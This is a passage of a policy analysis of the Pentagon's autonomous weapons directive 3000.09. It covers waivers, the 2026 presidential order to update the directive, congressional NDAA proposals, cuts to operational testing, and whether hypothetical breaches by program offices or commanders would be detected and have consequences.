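The waiver power is narrow on paper. A weapon that skips review under a waiver must still meet nearly the same standards as a reviewed one, and the Deputy Secretary cannot use paragraph 4.2 to excuse anyone from the law of war. But the waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

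That check matters most when time is short. Suppose the Army has a waiver for a munition that searches for artillery, and a unit needs it in three weeks. The Army still has to test the munition rigorously, because the testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway". But the Army now largely decides whether ten days of testing on a desert range is rigorous enough. The Pentagon's operational test office may also evaluate the munition, but only if the office oversees that program.

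Only Section 4 of the directive requires someone to confirm that a weapon's way of choosing targets takes account of the people and objects it should not hit. If the Deputy Secretary waives that section, no one has to make that specific confirmation.

The waiver doesn't cover a separate paragraph that bars combatant commanders from using weapons outside the exempt categories "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". A weapon with a waiver has no such approval, so on a literal reading a commander could receive the weapon but not be allowed to use it. The Pentagon presumably treats the waiver as a substitute for the approval, since the power to waive would otherwise be useless.

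### Rewriting the whole directive

A revision can do much more than a waiver. If a new version added a fifth exemption, for munitions that search only inside an area the military has declared hostile, a whole class of offensive weapons would skip senior review. They would need no waiver, so Congress would receive no waiver notices about them, and they would not appear on the yearly lists of reviewed and waived systems. Both the notices and the lists depend on a review process that the Pentagon defines.

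Until 2026 the Pentagon used this power sparingly, with one small amendment and one modest rewrite in more than a decade.

### The January order on AI vendors

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require AI vendors, in their contracts, to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The order did not amend the directive, but it made the directive more important to vendors because "lawful" and "permitted by Pentagon policy" are different tests. If the Deputy Secretary waives senior review for a munition, using it may still be lawful. A vendor that had accepted "any lawful use" could not cite the three officials' lack of approval as a reason to withhold its model. The dispute with Anthropic in February and March was over whether a company could insist on a stricter limit of its own.

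### What the June memorandum orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Its only sentence on Directive 3000.09 requires the Secretary to issue "an update" within 90 days, by 3 September, and the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that to account for changes in AI. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, although a yearly review could end with no changes.

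The update has to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI. The memorandum sets out that policy under four headings:

- *Adoption*: agencies speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
- *Adaptation*: agencies adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers.
- *Assurance*: AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it rigorously.
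- *Accountability*: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for this.

These headings could support opposite predictions about what will change. An official who thinks senior review is an unnecessary barrier can cite the first, while one who wants stricter tests can cite the third. The third might be quite demanding, because the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." This would seem to exclude a munition that flies beyond radio range, which the 2023 directive allows, if the definition applies to each weapon in flight, but it would exclude very little if the definition applies to a whole type of weapon over its years of service.

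The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, senior review or the waiver. "Appropriate human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The obligations listed under the accountability heading concern only civil liberties at home. This doesn't show that the drafters wanted to drop the human judgment standard, since they left the content of the update to the Pentagon.

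The memorandum sets stricter limits on another kind of exception. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but they must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Waivers for autonomous weapons have no maximum length.

In his June letter, Gallego objected to the "compressed, 90-day deadline", writing that it raised serious questions about whether anyone had sufficiently analyzed how the changes might increase the risks to American troops. He was also concerned that a revision might curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, which would change the standard itself as well as the procedure.

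### Whether the new version exists

Web and news searches in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no text of the new directive, no announcement of it and no report that the Pentagon had issued it. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, before it was due. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what, if anything, the new version changes.

The Pentagon may be late. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a missed deadline has no legal consequence. The Pentagon may also have finished the update and kept it internal. It published the earlier versions by choice. The memorandum does not order it to publish this one, but does refer to publishing some other documents, including a strategy for managing AI risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum mentions the updated directive but does not give a date or say whether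 the update will be published.

The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within the same 90 days, "to address sensitive national security issues". The annex belongs to the memorandum, not the directive, and could contain instructions about autonomous weapons or deal only with intelligence work.

Two things would help settle the matter. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a committee member could confirm receiving a notice. The department's website normally lists even classified directives by number, so a new date next to 3000.09 would show that a new version exists. If the Pentagon does withhold the text, the public would lose the access to the rules that it has had since 2012. The 2023 directive remains in force until a replacement takes effect.

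### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a new military command for drones and robots. The command could affect who brings weapons to senior review. A 30 November memo that Vincent obtained sets 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. Its planners were to consult Congress by the end of December about giving it the power to buy equipment and other powers like those of a military service. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

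Under the 2023 directive, the organizations that develop weapons must submit them for review. These are the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command. The other combatant commands only have duties as users. A new command that bought its own drones would need the same three approvals, but the directive doesn't make it responsible for requesting them. The Pentagon could fix this by adding the command to the list.

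Letting the new commander approve weapons would be a much bigger change. The same person would then be responsible for fielding drones quickly and for deciding whether they were ready. Nothing in Vincent's account of the memo suggests that anyone has proposed this. Under the current text, the commander could request a waiver only through one of the four officials.

### The attempts to write the rule into law

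The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the FY2027 NDAA, finished on 10 June, contains the most detailed proposal. It would codify senior review, require target records and an incident repository, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment."

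The committee drew substantially on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, as well as the one by Coons and Reed. Kelly aimed to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft therefore requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

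Accounts of the draft bill differ on whether it explains the human judgment standard. Liang treats its list of required features, such as supervision and a way to end an attack, as explaining the standard. NOTUS finds that the bill does not detail what the judgment would look like. The listed features describe the machine and don't specify what a person must know before approving a strike or how long the person should spend on it. An operator who approved each target after a few seconds, with a working stop button and full records, would seem to satisfy the list.

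Much of the draft law's language comes from the directive, including the standard that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons meet this standard. Under the directive, the services do most of the testing and the office evaluates it, so the draft would give more responsibility to an office that has lost most of its staff.

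The draft would also require systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy". This would give the directive some legal force, but presumably in whichever version was in force at the time. If the Pentagon relaxed its rule on testing, a weapon that met the relaxed rule would satisfy that part of the law. The review process would be harder to change once it was in statute, but a law that copied the entire existing process would include the waiver too.

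The House committee's version is less detailed. It would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but would leave the department to decide what the rule should be. The President gave a similar order on 5 June, the same day as the committee's version.

Democrats introduced several other bills in the weeks around the committee votes, including Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, which Liang does not list among the bills that supplied the committee's text. The committee's draft is less specific about protections against domestic surveillance than the proposals from Schiff and other Democratic senators. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went further than the draft on nuclear weapons by banning the use of AI to target them.

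### Where the defense bill stands

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July, 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate moved more slowly, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final text.

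The House Armed Services Committee released that text on 8 December. Its 4,110 pages include other legislation (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Neither chamber had voted on it then. The House planned to move it separately, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other measures, including a bill to keep the government funded after 11 December. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

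The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons are less certain to be in it. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the titles on procurement and on research and testing mentions the directive or human judgment. One heading covers the operational test office and the "availability of annual reports", and another covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The negotiators may still have kept the framework in a later title, which is where Congress put its two most recent provisions on the directive.

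### The case for a flexible policy

Supporters of leaving the matter to the Pentagon argue that a law would soon be out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers will create a policy and find "six months later it's outdated because of new innovations". He added that the discussion has to include what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond. If an enemy's new decoy makes a required test meaningless, the Pentagon can change a directive in weeks but would have to wait for Congress to change a statute.

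A law could also cover weapons that lawmakers never had in mind. For example, the Senate draft's manual-control requirement might apply to munitions that fly beyond radio range. The Pentagon could correct such an error in its own policy by signing a revision.

This argument is strong for test methods and technical requirements but weaker for the central parts of the directive, which have gone out of date more slowly. The definition of an autonomous weapon was almost the same in 2023 as in 2012, although image recognition had improved greatly in between. Which officials must approve a weapon doesn't depend on the state of AI. Horowitz told NOTUS that his office drafted the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. If he is right, the text needs fewer rewrites than Rounds's remark suggests.

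Congress also acts faster here than in most fields because it passes a defense bill every year, as often as the Pentagon must now review the directive. It could correct a mistake in one year's law the next year, if members noticed the mistake in several thousand pages of text and agreed on a fix.

### The case for a law

The main argument for a statute is that the people the directive restrains can also rewrite it. The Pentagon says a person will always be responsible for the use of force, and may mean it. But to change that policy, an official would need only the Secretary's or the Deputy Secretary's signature. If the rule were in a statute, the official would have to persuade Congress, and the attempt would usually become public.

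Gallego told NOTUS that once AI takes people out of the decision to kill, "it becomes easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. Gillibrand said that current law is not keeping up and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Both remarks are reasons not to let one department decide whether people stay involved in these decisions, though neither shows that the Pentagon plans to remove them.

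The directive's wording changed from "shall" to "will" in 2023. This troubled Human Rights Watch because "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" only suggests that something is certain to happen. The difference may be slight in an internal order, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing the obligation into law.

A law would not prevent every error that worries its supporters. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew scrutiny to the military's use of AI to identify targets, but NOTUS does not report that an autonomous weapon chose the school. Requiring a person to approve each strike would not have helped if that person saw the same wrong label, though requiring a check of the data's age might have. The Senate draft's records and incident repository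 would at least make it easier to find out what went wrong.

Horowitz, who led the directive's last revision, is not especially concerned about a new version because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress "could make a difference" with legislation that enshrines the central role of people in decisions to use force.

It seems sensible for Congress to fix the few points that don't depend on technology, such as the need for a human decision to use force and the offices that must approve a weapon, and to leave test methods and interface design to the Pentagon. Congress could also put an end date on waivers. If a munition fielded under a waiver had to pass senior review within six months or leave service, commanders could still have it in an emergency, but it could not stay in use for years without that review.

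## Whether a public rule with hidden applications works as a check

A rule works as a check on an organization only if people can recognize a breach, someone independent of the decision learns of it, and that discovery has consequences, such as a halt to the program or a loss of money. A speed limit meets these conditions on a road with radar and traffic courts. On a private road without police, the same sign may still slow down drivers who choose to obey it.

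The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague, but many other clauses of the directive are specific enough for an informed reader to recognize a breach. It is less clear whether anyone independent would learn of a breach, or whether it would have consequences. Three hypothetical breaches of specific clauses help to test this.

### A mislabeled munition

Suppose the Army develops a loitering munition that can search for tanks by itself. The program office records that an operator will always pick each target, which would make the munition semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. But the Army also plans to release it where radio contact is poor and let the software choose targets. Exempting the munition therefore breaches paragraph 1.2.d.(1) of Directive 3000.09, which exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is meant to function as an autonomous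 weapon.

Many insiders would know the facts, including the engineers who wrote the search mode and the crews who trained with it. A military lawyer would have a file on the munition, because semi-autonomous weapons also need a legal review. The three approving officials might never hear of it, since nobody has to send them the record of the exemption.

None of the three reporting laws would apply, because the Army has not received a waiver or submitted the munition for review, and the directive has not changed.

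The program office might also have made an honest mistake. Just Security says no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a colleague who shared the office's reading would see nothing to report. The public might see a company video of the munition finding a tank unaided, but a video cannot show how the Army intends to use the munition.

### An update that outgrows its approval

Suppose a munition did go through senior review, and officials approved it to attack one model of tank in open desert. Two years after fielding, a software update enables it to recognize towed howitzers and to operate in towns. Its targets and environment now differ substantially from what the officials approved, so paragraph 1.2.c.(2) requires a new review. But the program office treats the update as routine and sends it to the units.

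People outside the program have a better chance of noticing this breach. The service has to test changes made after the first operational tests, and work with the operational test office and the research under secretary to monitor whether changes call for more testing. A modification also needs a legal review. But testers mainly want to know whether an update is safe, and a safe update could still fall outside the approval. To notice that, they would need the wording of the approval, which the directive does not require anyone to give them.

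The directive requires officials to record why a weapon belongs in an exempt category, but not why they considered a change too small for a new review, so the latter decision may leave no document. The flow chart combines the two issues in its opening question of whether the weapon is close enough to an approved one or is meant only for semi-autonomous use. A program office that answers yes proceeds under the ordinary acquisition rules.

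Congress could end up with a false impression of the munition. It would have appeared on a yearly list of approved weapons with its approval date, but no law requires the Pentagon to add that the munition now attacks different targets in different places. The public would see the same airframe as before.

### A strike outside the approval

A commander can also break the rules with a correctly labeled and approved weapon. For example, the three officials might approve an armed drone boat for attacking warships in open water, and a commander in a crisis might send several into a crowded harbor, where they sink a patrol boat and a ferry. Paragraph 2.12.a requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing, training, doctrine and approval, and 2.12.c bars them from using an autonomous weapon that falls outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

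The operators would know where the boats had gone, as would the commander's staff and legal advisers. They would have trained on the manual but might never have seen the approval, especially if it was classified and nobody thought they needed to know its terms. If the manual mentions only open water, they could still recognize the breach, but they would then have to report the person who gives them orders.

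The three reporting laws don't require notice of how commanders use a weapon. Other Pentagon rules require units to report suspected violations of the law of war, so sinking the ferry could lead to an investigation. If the boats had sunk only the patrol boat, the strike might have been lawful but outside the approval, and no one would have had a specific duty to tell Congress.

The public would be most likely to see this breach, because people in the harbor could film it on their phones. But someone watching the ferry burn could not tell whether the commander had exceeded the approval or the officials had approved attacks in harbors. The first would call for disciplining the commander, and the second for a better review.

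### How independent the inside reviewers are

The approving officials are independent of the program office, which helps somewhat, but not of the department's leadership. The under secretaries work for the Secretary, and the President can dismiss them. Emil Michael, who argued against Anthropic's limits on the military use of its model, is the research under secretary, so a weapon that needs senior review cannot enter formal development without his approval. That doesn't show he would approve a bad weapon, but if a Secretary has promised thousands of drones by a certain date, every official who reports to him has a reason to avoid causing a delay.

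The three officials' differing responsibilities partly offset this. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has to consider the troops a faulty weapon might fire on, and any one of the three can block approval. But this protection covers only weapons that reach the officials, and neither the mislabeled munition nor the update would reach them.

Lawyers are well placed to notice a wrong label because they review far more weapons than the approving officials do, including semi-autonomous weapons, exempt weapons and modifications. However, the legal review must address whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, and the directive is neither kind of law. A lawyer could therefore find the mislabeled munition lawful and end the review without addressing the label. The Pentagon's general counsel, who coordinates the reviews of weapons submitted for senior approval, also reports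 to the Secretary.

The directive applies to the department's internal watchdog, the inspector general, but gives that office no part in the reviews. The office can still investigate, and it often publishes the results. Federal law limits its independence by letting the Secretary block an audit on certain national security grounds, although Congress must then receive notice. President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025.

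A search found no audit by the DoD inspector general or GAO of how the Pentagon applies the directive, though a classified one might exist. The inspector general's closest public work seems to be *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which found that the Pentagon's AI office was overdue in writing an implementation plan for the department's AI strategy. The AI office has a seat on the working group for autonomous weapons, but the evaluation concerned its general duties.

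### The test office's budget

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the strongest claim to independence of anyone inside the Pentagon. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and required it to report to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. A tester from this office could find that an update has changed what a munition attacks and include that in a report to Congress.

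The Pentagon wants to cut spending on operational testing by two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, shows $336.1 million for operational testing in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027. Over the same period, total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the test office's share would fall from about 0.16% to about 0.03%.

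This request is separate from the reorganization that Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered in May 2025, which was supposed to cut the office's budget by almost 80 percent. Congress still gave the office nearly as much for 2026 as it had received in 2025, so it may reject the new cut too. Congress has also required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

Hegseth argued that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. Both claims could be true, because a second set of testers takes time and sometimes repeats work but also exposes a service's mistakes.

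The office's staff shrank faster than its budget. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. (The lawmakers' letter of August 2026 gives a higher starting figure, 126.) The land warfare team, which would presumably cover an anti-tank munition, went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5. According to GAO, the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

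Rank also matters. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the services. The reorganization replaced them with staff who supervise nobody, although the current director is trying to restore some seniority. A junior official who is right that an update needs more tests will still find it harder to insist on them to a general who wants the munition next month.

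The gaps are probably widest for the kind of weapon the directive covers. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those on the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. The letter from Senator Warren's office also quotes GAO's concerns that the services may be using such routes "to avoid operational and live fire testing requirements". When the office does not oversee a program, the service largely judges its own tests, as it would under a waiver.

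### What follows when someone finds a breach

The directive contains no penalty and does not require anyone to suspend a weapon that skipped review. An acquisition under secretary who discovered the mislabeled munition could halt its fielding and send it to the other approvers. The Deputy Secretary could also waive the review, since the text does not seem to rule out a waiver for a weapon that units already have. The waiver would require notice to Congress, so a reporting law would first apply when the Deputy Secretary excused the breach.

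Outside auditors can recommend changes but cannot impose them. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's policies for testing weapons. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026. The evaluation of the AI office had a partly better result. The DoD Office of Inspector General closed one recommendation after the office showed that it had completed the overdue plan, though completing a missing document is much easier than fixing a weapon that soldiers already depend on.

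Congress can do more, because it can withhold money. But it would first have to learn of the breach, and in all three imagined cases that would depend on a leak, a complaint or a good question in a closed hearing.

### Agencies the policy does not bind

Some parts of the government have no published rule to breach. The most important example is probably the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch notes, has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

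If the CIA bought the same munition as the Army and released it to search for vehicles along a mountain road, the directive would not require a senior review, a documented exemption or a waiver. The yearly report to Congress would probably not mention the CIA's use of the munition either. The law requiring the report, the U.S. Congress's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, covers approval and deployment "by the United States", but its list of approvals includes only weapons that defense officials have approved for use by the US military. The agency may have strict internal rules of its own, and the congressional intelligence committees can ask about them, but outsiders cannot compare its conduct with those rules because they have not seen them.

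The gap also affects weapons that the Pentagon develops. The directive's design and testing rules apply while a military service is designing a drone, but its rules on how commanders use the drone stop applying if the service hands it to the CIA. The Goalkeeper drone shows that such cooperation is realistic, since Navy researchers helped develop it and the CIA reportedly got it to the region of the war in Ukraine.

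President Trump's June 2026 memorandum applies to national security agencies generally and revokes some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The memorandum orders only the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch wants a national law or policy that covers the whole government, which would at least give the CIA's lawyers and overseers a published text to apply.

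### What the public rule does without public results

A defender of the arrangement can reply that this standard is too strict for a published rule, which changes behavior in some ways even when outsiders cannot see the results.

One of these ways is through insiders, such as an engineer who notices that the munition now recognizes howitzers. She can open the directive at home, read that a new target set may require a new review, and quote that clause when she raises the matter with her supervisor. If the rule were secret, she might not know it existed, or might need permission to show it to a lawyer. Because the rule is public, she can also ask a member of Congress what the clause means without revealing anything about the munition. To discuss details of the munition, she would have to go to someone with a clearance, such as an investigator in the inspector general's office.

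This reply is strong for the mislabeled munition and the update, because many people would know the facts. It is weaker when the breach depends on the terms of an approval that the insider has never read, and it always requires someone willing to risk their career. No case of an insider reporting a breach of the directive has become public, which could mean that there are few breaches, that complaints stay internal, or that nobody complains.

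The rule also shapes weapons before any official reviews them. Companies know that the Pentagon wants limits on time and area, a display that crews can understand and software that engineers can correct quickly. The military services may support only weapons consistent with these standards. A firm that leaves out the area limit risks building something it cannot sell, so it has reason to include the limit from the start. In 2023 the Department of Defense publicly repeated that a weapon should have demonstrated its reliability under realistic conditions, which gave companies another reason to prepare for such tests.

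Kahn described a belief among some Pentagon leaders that the 2012 review was a barrier, which is some evidence for this effect. If that belief held proposals back, the text had a practical effect, though it may have discouraged good proposals along with bad ones. But influence on design does little to prevent the harbor strike, where the boats worked as designed and the commander sent them to the wrong place.

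A third reply is that officials know their records may become public through declassification, a leak or an investigation, and that readers will then compare their decisions with a text that was public at the time. An official who exempted the mislabeled munition could not claim that the standard was obscure. The 2023 directive strengthened this check by requiring a record of each exemption. The prospect of later judgment probably makes careful people more careful. It deters someone less if they expect to have retired by then, and it could fail in the case of the update, because the program office may have written nothing down.

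These replies are good reasons to prefer a public rule to a secret one. A public rule makes breaches less likely and gives insiders a better chance of stopping them. But it doesn't provide an independent person whose job is to look for breaches, and publishing results wouldn't automatically provide one either.

### What each remedy would catch

The proposed remedies differ in what they would reveal, and some of the most discussed would not catch any of the three breaches.

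| Remedy | What it would reveal, and to whom | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or delayed counts of reviews and waivers | The public would learn whether the process produces decisions | None of the three |
| Counts of exemptions, by category | The public would learn how many weapons skip review | Mislabeling, but only as a suspicious pattern |
| Full decisions, published after a delay | The public would learn what officials approved, and for which uses | All three, years late and only if records survive |
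| Outside auditors with clearances | Auditors would see the files, and the public a summary | Mislabeling, and updates if they can also see software records |
| Target records and an incident repository | Investigators would see what a weapon attacked and why | The harbor strike, and some updates |
| Wider duties for the test office | Testers and Congress would see how updates change a weapon | Updates |

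Counts of exemptions would be more useful than counts of reviews, which omit weapons that never entered review. If the services exempted 60 munitions as semi-autonomous in a year and sent none to senior review, a committee would have reason to ask for some of the files. It still could not tell from the number alone whether any of the munitions had been misclassified.

Publishing full decisions after a delay would let outsiders compare an approval with what happened. If the harbor strike took place in 2028 and the decision was published in 2038, readers would learn only then whether the approval covered harbors. By that time the drone boats might be obsolete, which would make disclosure safe but also limit its value. The delay also has to be long enough to protect targeting methods that newer weapons still use.

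Outside auditors with security clearances look like the best remedy for mislabeling. They could check a random sample instead of every weapon. If one exemption in ten is wrong, auditors who check ten files from a large number have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one error. With 20 files, the chance is about 88 percent. They would need to compare each file with the weapon's software and training plans, since a false label can look convincing on paper. They could then publish a finding such as "two of 20 exemptions were not justified", from which an enemy would learn almost nothing.

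GAO has already done a similar review of the Navy's efforts to develop autonomous ships and submarines, following a request in a 2021 House report. It gave the Pentagon a draft in December 2024, issued a report classified Secret in March 2025, and published a version without the classified details in June 2026. In the public version, GAO still criticized unclear responsibilities for creating "inefficiencies and confusion" and warned that the Navy risked not meeting the fleet's urgent needs. The review shows that cleared outsiders can examine secret weapons programs and report to the public, but the process can be slow. About five years passed between the request and the public version. The auditors were also examining management, not whether anyone had followed Directive 3000.09.

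The records and incident repository in the Senate committee's draft defense bill, which Liang describes, would help most after a strike. An investigator could check which objects the drone boats had identified and where the boats were when they attacked. To establish a breach, the investigator would also need the record of the approval, so the same person should have access to both kinds of record. The repository would do little about a mislabeled munition that has so far worked well.

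Detection would still need to lead to consequences. Congress could prohibit spending on any weapon whose exemption the auditors dispute until the three officials have reviewed it, perhaps with an exception for weapons already in combat. It could also put the main standards into law. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, aims to set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If such requirements became law, military lawyers would have to consider them in the legal reviews they already conduct for every such weapon, including those that never reach the three officials.
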